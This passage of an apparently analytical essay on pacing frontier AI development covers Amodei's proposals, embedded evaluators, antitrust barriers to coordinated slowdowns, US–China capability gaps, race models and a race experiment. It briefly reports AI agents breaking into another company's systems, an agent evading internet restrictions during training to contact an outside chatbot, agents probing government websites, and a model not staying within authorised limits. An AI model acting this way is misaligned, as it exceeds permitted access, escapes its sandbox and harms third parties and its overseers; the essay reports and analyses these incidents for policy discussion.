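- The government would have a role in pacing the frontier as a whole.

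Because the first two principles cover training and internal use, they could have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI had great benefits, and that developers could build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but finds no explanation for Amodei's belief that safe development is possible. The choice between slowing down and stopping depends heavily on this belief, because a slower pace would only postpone the danger if safety researchers could never catch up.

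Mowshowitz also doubts that the audits would have enough force. A company that wanted to mislead the government could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but contained little useful information. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it follows in practice. A speed limit would face a similar problem, since the government would have to choose something to measure. If it limited the share of research that AI does without supervision, for example, companies could assign people to approve the work without reading it carefully.

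### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied "Dario is right" but did not announce a policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases is much weaker than pacing, because a company could keep using the withheld models to build better ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the responsibility on each company, saying that a company should not release a product it lacks confidence in (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*).

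Anthropic chose its first evaluator within a week. On 18 September, it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says pooled or government money should eventually replace its own.

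In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. The evaluators can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

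METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

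METR's right to publish makes this arrangement more useful for coordination than the audits in the White House Accord, which go to a committee of the company's own board. If METR reported that Anthropic was keeping a commitment, OpenAI could read the report. Anthropic could learn as much about OpenAI only if OpenAI had an equally independent evaluator.

Independent evaluation has been difficult to arrange. Earlier in the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, though the same information can be relevant to judging a model's risks. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, said METR was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. More than 100 researchers, including the AI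 pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked companies to choose evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

The number of evaluators is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Mowshowitz wrote on 3 December that developers were letting evaluators in but had not given them the full employee-like access promised.

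By early December, the companies had begun work on embedded evaluators, while agreed limits on the pace of development were still a proposal. The evaluators could report on what a company was doing but could not make it slow down.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 without a public agreement between them. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give more detail about that summer. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

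| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September until it was confident in additional safeguards |
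| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, announced on 30 November |

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations in the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

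Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In a post that appears in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining to improve the next model's security and alignment. Of all the pauses, this one comes closest to pacing, because the company delayed a more capable model to give its safety work more time. Most of the others followed failures that a company had to repair anyway.

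The pauses show that a developer can stop important work without first getting a promise from its rivals, but not that it could do so for long. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can handle. If rivals kept doubling that length every four months, their models could handle tasks about 8 per cent longer than those of a company that made no progress for two weeks, and about 27 per cent longer after six weeks. The tasks would be eight times as long after a year and 64 times as long after two years. The actual pauses set companies back less than this because they stopped only part of each company's work. Still, the estimates suggest why a company might accept a delay of weeks on its own but not the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

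A company that pauses after an accident also benefits from the pause. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. Such a company might not pause when the danger is mainly to other people, or when no accident has happened yet. The pauses also did not make the companies more cautious in every respect, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

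### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that want to slow AI development together have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the reasons for them.

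Agreements to restrict output are usually in this group. If oil companies all agree to pump less, they can charge more, and their customers have nowhere else to go. An agreement between AI developers to build or release fewer models would look similar, even if its purpose was safety. The antitrust risk depends on how they design it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any that fail. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone had investigated the danger and found a way to reduce it. There are four versions of the scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests how risky each would be:

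| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| They agree in advance to pause under certain conditions | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which decides when they must pause | Between the two |
| A law requires it | Low |

The features that would make a voluntary scheme work also create the legal problem. Developers would want firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these would help prove in court that competitors had made an agreement.

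A safety justification may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the association could not argue that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since an AI disaster could be catastrophic and most of the victims would not be the companies' customers. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so this distinction depends mostly on how much greater the danger from AI is.

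Even a company with a good chance of winning an antitrust suit might avoid an agreement, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. A company can lawfully pause on its own, but competitors that make a series of similar announcements could still be sued.

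### What existing law allows

The companies can already cooperate on much safety work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. If the companies notify the government of a venture, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Holland & Knight's lawyers call this protection partial. It suits companies that do safety research together, but it is a poor fit for an agreement to restrict each company's own research, because the law is meant to encourage joint research.

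In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking the law, because this is very different from sharing prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sees the statement as a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models and attempts to misuse them. The statement is less helpful for agreements about release dates, capabilities or the speed of development.

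Holland & Knight distinguish a collective promise to slow development from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much easier to defend, but it does not remove the incentive to race, which limits on pace are supposed to address.

### Guidance, exemptions and government-run talks

After Amodei's essay, current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of the companies' request for legal protection. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe and that the law did not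 prohibit legitimate cooperation on security.

According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had by 7 October asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Stanley Woodward, then head of the antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but invited the companies to bring specific concerns to the department.

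The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, co-led by Woodward, on 5 November. On 3 December, the department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' own controls over the AI they build or use (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)). That guidance does not cover agreements between competitors. The department and the FTC have also been revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the new version to explain when courts should judge an agreement to pause by the rule of reason.

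Policymakers have several ways to give companies more certainty:

| Option | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Explain which kinds of cooperation the agencies consider lawful | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Business review letter | Tell companies whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan | Has the same limits, and covers only that plan |
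| Statutory exemption | Protect companies that make an approved agreement | Could protect ordinary collusion if Congress wrote it too broadly |
| Government-run talks | Let officials supervise what competitors discuss | Does not make an agreement lawful by itself |
| Mandatory limits | Require every covered developer to slow down, with no need for an agreement | Congress would have to agree on the limits and pass them |

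Amodei favoured having the government mediate the talks, or at least make them possible. Officials could stop companies from discussing prices or customers, but their approval might not protect the companies from antitrust liability later. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

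Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many thought guidance would be useful. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. Another noted that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse to set standards that reduce competition. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and sharing information about threats, but it would give little protection to an agreement to slow down, because companies would still face the private lawsuits that worry their lawyers most.

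Felstead considers mandatory limits the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's five principles would have this advantage. As of November, however, the federal proposals for compulsory audits and powers to suspend dangerous systems had not become law (Tam, in *United States*).

### Would an exemption serve the largest companies?

Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". A leading company has an obvious reason to like a slowdown, because it can keep its lead while spending less. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits have fixed costs, which are easier for a large company to bear. A $20 million audit, for example, would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 20 per cent if it were $100 million. Il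 Foglio similarly argues that Anthropic, which accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily, would gain an advantage if the government then forced them on competitors that found them more expensive.

These criticisms do not show that pacing is unnecessary. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma all benefit from getting out of it, so one would expect a measure that worked to bring them some benefit. The important questions are whether the public benefits too, and whether the limits do more to reduce danger than to protect the leading companies from competition.

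Some critics of an exemption still support talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" but propose their own way to organise safety discussions. Felstead, who supports coordinated pauses, opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

Townhall objected that Amodei's first essay said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei responded in his second essay, in November, that following AI safety laws should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. He also wrote that states should usually be free to pass stricter rules. His proposal is therefore less generous to large companies than a law that replaced both liability and state regulation.

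The case for agreed limits leaves open which companies would have to slow down. If the limits slowed every developer by the same proportion, the leaders would stay in front. If smaller competitors were exempt whatever their capability, they could catch up and continue the race without restraint. A limit based on capability would avoid both outcomes by letting companies behind the frontier develop at full speed until they reached the restricted level. The leaders would lose some of their advantage during the slowdown, so their willingness to accept such a limit would be a good test of whether they wanted safety or protection from competition.

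## The case against slowing down

The US government doubts that limiting the pace of AI would do more good than harm. President Trump has said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he calls almost completely good (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). After a summit in China in November, he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

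Some developers are also unconvinced that a slowdown is needed. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Opponents of a slowdown make four separate arguments:

- Delay would cost lives and income.
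- Early rules would fix the wrong standards.
- Developers already lose money and reputation when they fail in public.
- Foreign rivals would overtake the United States.

### The cost of delay

If AI is going to cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it will mean that some people die or stay poor. Economists have studied this trade-off in medicine. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the drop the law caused.

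How much delay is acceptable depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by one year would result in a million deaths. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the probability of an accident that would kill 100 million people by at least one percentage point. If the accident would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of one in 8,000 would be enough.

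People who expect only moderate accidents can reasonably oppose a delay that people who fear extinction would support. The same reasoning applies in the innovation zone, where developers lose more by being cautious than they would from the disasters that caution prevents. But slowing the frontier would not stop hospitals and businesses from using the models they already have, so a delay would hold back only the benefits that need more capable models.

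### Rules written too early

Adam Thierer, an American policy researcher, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with particular harms as they appear. Officials who write rules before anyone understands a technology may guard against the wrong danger. The computing thresholds in existing AI laws may be an example, since better training methods are making them less reliable.

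Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that regulation would have less force until companies had scientifically valid ways to test their models, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies from one country decide both the standards and how fast the technology should advance.

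These are good reasons to avoid detailed standards that are hard to change. They are weaker reasons not to slow down, because a slower pace would give researchers more time to develop valid tests before governments had to rely on them. Waiting for better knowledge while development continues at full speed is also risky, since businesses may come to depend on a technology before anyone discovers its flaws.

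### The penalty for public failure

A developer whose model causes an accident can lose customers, face lawsuits and attract stricter regulation. Meta's delay of Muse and OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident suggest that companies take these risks seriously even without an agreement to slow down. If the risks are serious enough, government limits would slow down companies that were already careful.

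The penalty for a failure depends on people noticing it and blaming the right company. Both conditions hold for airlines, because nobody can hide a crash and investigators find out what caused it. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told AP that the public tolerates serious AI failures but not airline crashes. AI companies can also keep failures during internal use secret, at least for a while.

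In the short race that Han and colleagues modelled, an unsafe developer could win the prize even if customers caught it in every round, so exposure may come too late. Public failure is therefore a stronger deterrent for a company selling many similar products over many years than for one that expects a single breakthrough to settle the competition.

### The foreign rival

The argument about foreign rivals is different because it applies even to people who would like everyone to slow down. If American developers slowed and Chinese developers did not, China might end up with the most capable models, with no gain in safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead. He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American companies to remain at the frontier. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd).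 SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

Bessent also claimed that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models. The Hugging Face incident contradicts this, because OpenAI's agents carried out that attack. An American lead protects Americans from foreign models only if American developers can control their own models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes giving up safety rules to win a race and identifies several assumptions behind the case for doing so. Two are that a lead will last and that regulation would slow developers enough to endanger it. The most important is that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. This has some intuitive appeal because military superiority has often deterred attacks, but a weapon that its owner cannot control may harm both sides.

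### How far ahead the American developers are

The available estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed ones. The comparison is a rough guide because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones.

| Estimate | Abilities tested | How far open-weight models lag |
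|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A wide range | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimate is that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combined many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher, and a result too close to call doesn't count. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

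Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and leading American companies keep some of their most capable models to themselves. The scores also suggest a larger gap. On average, the best closed model was 8 points ahead, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

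*How far behind are open models* suggests, from imperfect data, that open models are almost twice as far behind as public tests indicate. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as an American model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

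The tests covered only cybersecurity, so they do not show that China is catching up in AI generally. The institute treats the results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because the networks had no active defenders and it used fewer of them than short tasks. The institute may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models by not tuning its methods to them.

The estimate also leaves out the biggest recent advance, in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim that open-weight developers will match these jumps as quickly. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven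 months in October. The evidence is therefore consistent with a lead of roughly four to eight months, but does not clearly show whether the lead is growing.

### How long a slowdown the lead would allow

If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the lead would disappear in the time it now represents. A partial slowdown would use it up more gradually:

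| Speed of American developers | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half of today's | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters of today's | 16 months | 28 months |

A gentle slowdown does not delay a given danger any longer than a sharp one, even though the bottom row makes a long slowdown look feasible. Suppose American developers are a year away from a dangerous capability and Chinese developers are six months behind them. At full speed, the Americans would reach it in month 12 and the Chinese in month 18. The Americans could slow to two-thirds of their speed and reach it in month 18, but if they slowed any further, the Chinese would reach it first.

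American developers acting alone can therefore delay by no more than their lead, however they spread the delay out. Four to eight months would be useful for safety research, but it is less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. A delay that long would require China to slow down too, which is the purpose of the agreements between governments that he proposed.

A short lead also weakens the argument for racing. If Chinese developers can match each American advance within months, taking extra risks to get there sooner gains only a few months of superiority. Those months would matter a great deal if they decided the competition, as Trump's remark implies, but much less if it continued afterwards.

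### Whether leaders pull their followers along

These calculations assume that Chinese developers would keep their current speed whatever American developers did. But followers can learn from leaders by reading their research, seeing which abilities are possible, and training their own models on the answers of more capable ones, a technique called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks, perhaps because it transfers some skills better than others.

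If followers depended entirely on leaders, leaders would lose none of their lead by slowing down, because everybody would slow down together. Even partial dependence could make a large difference. Suppose, in the example above, that half of any American slowdown carried over to China. American developers could then work at half speed while Chinese developers worked at three-quarters. Both would reach the dangerous capability in month 24, so the longest possible delay would be a year instead of six months.

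The evidence that leaders speed up followers is only suggestive. The lag in Epoch AI's general scores stayed at three to four months while both groups improved a great deal. This could be because followers were copying leaders, or because both groups were independently benefiting from better chips and methods. Followers' models are also often much cheaper to run, which may reflect copying, efficient engineering or both. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the American models, at advertised prices.

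Copying also complicates Bessent's claim that the best defence is to stay in front. A lead gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download models with similar abilities. But if followers are always about six months behind, defenders have about six months to prepare for each new ability however fast the frontier moves, and faster progress gives them more abilities to prepare for in that time.

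### When a lead makes a race more dangerous

Supporters of racing usually assume that a wider American lead is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds that this is true only under some conditions.

In one model, two states race to use a technology that would give the first to succeed a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of victory but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the end of each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and at level 3 it can use the technology safely.

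The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, but if there is a disaster, both get −1. *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the states, or how bad it would be for one if the other won. Since *e* is less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

A simplified version of the choice facing the state that is behind shows why it might still take the risk. Suppose that it expects to lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has a probability *w* of winning and a probability *d* of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses as expected. Acting is better when

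*−d − (1 − w − d)·e > −e*, which simplifies to *e > d/(w + d)*

If gambling gives the state a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, it will gamble when it considers defeat more than half as bad as disaster. If its technology is so poor that its chance of winning is only 1 per cent, it will gamble only when it considers defeat more than 91 per cent as bad as disaster, so it will probably give up. If it catches up with its rival, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, perhaps with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. It also has a reasonable hope of winning later with a safe version, so it has less reason to be reckless.

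The full model has three main outcomes, which depend on the enmity multiplied by how effective the less advanced technology is:

| Enmity × effectiveness | What the state that is behind does | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Waits, as its rival does, until the technology is safe | Neither |
| Moderate | Waits unless it catches up, then takes some risk | A close race |
| High | Takes a large risk while it is still behind | A race with a clear leader |

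These results hold when the weaker version is fairly safe and the most powerful one is moderately dangerous, among other conditions. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. One who is far behind gives up and one who is level has no need to cheat, but one who is a little behind might win by taking a shortcut. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found, in an online experiment, that players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

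If China is only months behind, it is more likely to try to win by cutting corners on safety than to give up. The danger of an American lead then depends mostly on enmity, and it grows as both governments become more convinced that whoever wins AI wins everything. If enmity is high, a slowdown that let China catch up would make a shared disaster less likely but an American defeat more likely. If enmity is moderate, the same slowdown would make both disaster and defeat more likely.

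Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so we can't tell from the model which case applies. The model also assumes that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is, that spending more does not speed up research, and that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour consistent with their interests, though real governments might behave more dangerously. Stafford and colleagues advise against taking their results as a reason to manage the gap between two powers. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to discourage both sides from using a particularly risky technology.

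### Limits on chip exports

The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips to preserve its lead. It still allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, VOA reports. In mid-November, the Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access, including access through data centres in other countries, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Bessent said after the November summit that the restrictions on advanced chips would continue (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

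Export limits could give American developers more room to slow down. In the earlier example, where China is six months behind, limits that slowed Chinese developers by a quarter would mean they reached the dangerous capability in month 24 instead of month 18. American developers could then take an extra year without losing first place. This is probably the best safety argument for the limits, but it works only if the American companies use the time to be careful. If they continue at full speed, the limits widen their lead but don't delay the dangerous capability.

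The limits may also increase enmity. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has more reason to fear defeat. In the model, the worst result would be limits that anger China and keep it behind but leave it capable enough to gamble. Limits strong enough to make it give up would be safer, but they would be hard to achieve, since China is investing heavily in its own chip production and companies can rent computing power abroad.

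The measured gaps do not show how well the restrictions have worked. Chinese open-weight models remained within months of the frontier despite several years of restrictions, but the gap might have been smaller without them. Selling some chips under licence could reduce the resentment while giving up part of the delay. A government that wanted China to agree to limits on AI could also offer to relax the restrictions in return, but not if it had already relaxed them for nothing.

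### The US–China dialogue

The US and China have begun to discuss AI risks while continuing to compete. Xinhua described their officials' exchanges on AI during trade talks in September as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping then met at the White House, and the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

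On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua's account, quoted by Rediff, Xi called more generally for the two countries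 to keep AI under human control.

None of this limits the pace of development. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. It may be useful because it reduces the danger of an accidental war without requiring either side to give up an advantage. If regular talks also reduced enmity, they would make the race in the model less dangerous, whichever country was ahead.

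Sharing safety methods could make a disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version before mastering the technology if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to share safety research only once it greatly reduces the risk. Shared testing methods may be less of a problem, since a good test can also show that a model is too dangerous to use.

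## What makes developers cut corners

Which policies will work depends on why developers skip precautions. Fines, liability and compulsory insurance should work if developers weigh the danger to themselves, because these measures make carelessness more expensive. But if developers mainly react to their rivals, a company about to be overtaken may cut corners whatever it might have to pay later. Governments would then have to change the competition itself, for instance by influencing how many companies take part or how much the winner gets.

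Nobody has tested these explanations on AI companies. The best evidence so far is one experiment with paid volunteers and a few economic models.

### The race experiment

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the research on selective regulation, published the experiment in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other player's for "technological supremacy".

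In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

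Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything at the end. A player who was unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and being unsafe half the time halved that risk. The loss affected only the player who had caused it.

For players who made the same choice in every round, the expected totals were:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Safe, with an unsafe rival |
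|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the risk was 90 per cent, two unsafe players could expect about a ninth of what two safe players got. If people responded mainly to the size of the risk, players in that group should have been much more careful.

### How the players behaved

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by each player's choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups made the unsafe choice 56 per cent of the time.

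The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Those players were unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison. But they played months after the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and allowed for paired players influencing each other.

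Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had chosen safely in the previous round, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a regression coefficient of 0.607). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to 65 per cent.

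The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. The type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own underlying tendency to be unsafe, puts the effect at about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers warn that their regressions do not isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that has already happened in the game.

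The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices. Players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again when they were ahead.

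The rules of the game may partly explain this. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could act unsafely without risk and earn more in every round. Outside the game, a company in third place can still cause a disaster.

Even at the 90 per cent maximum, a single unsafe move in a nine-round game carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Against a rival who was always safe, that move won the whole prize and raised the player's expected total from 59 points to about 99. A player who only wanted to edge ahead therefore had a good reason to make one unsafe move at every level of risk.

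### The fitted model

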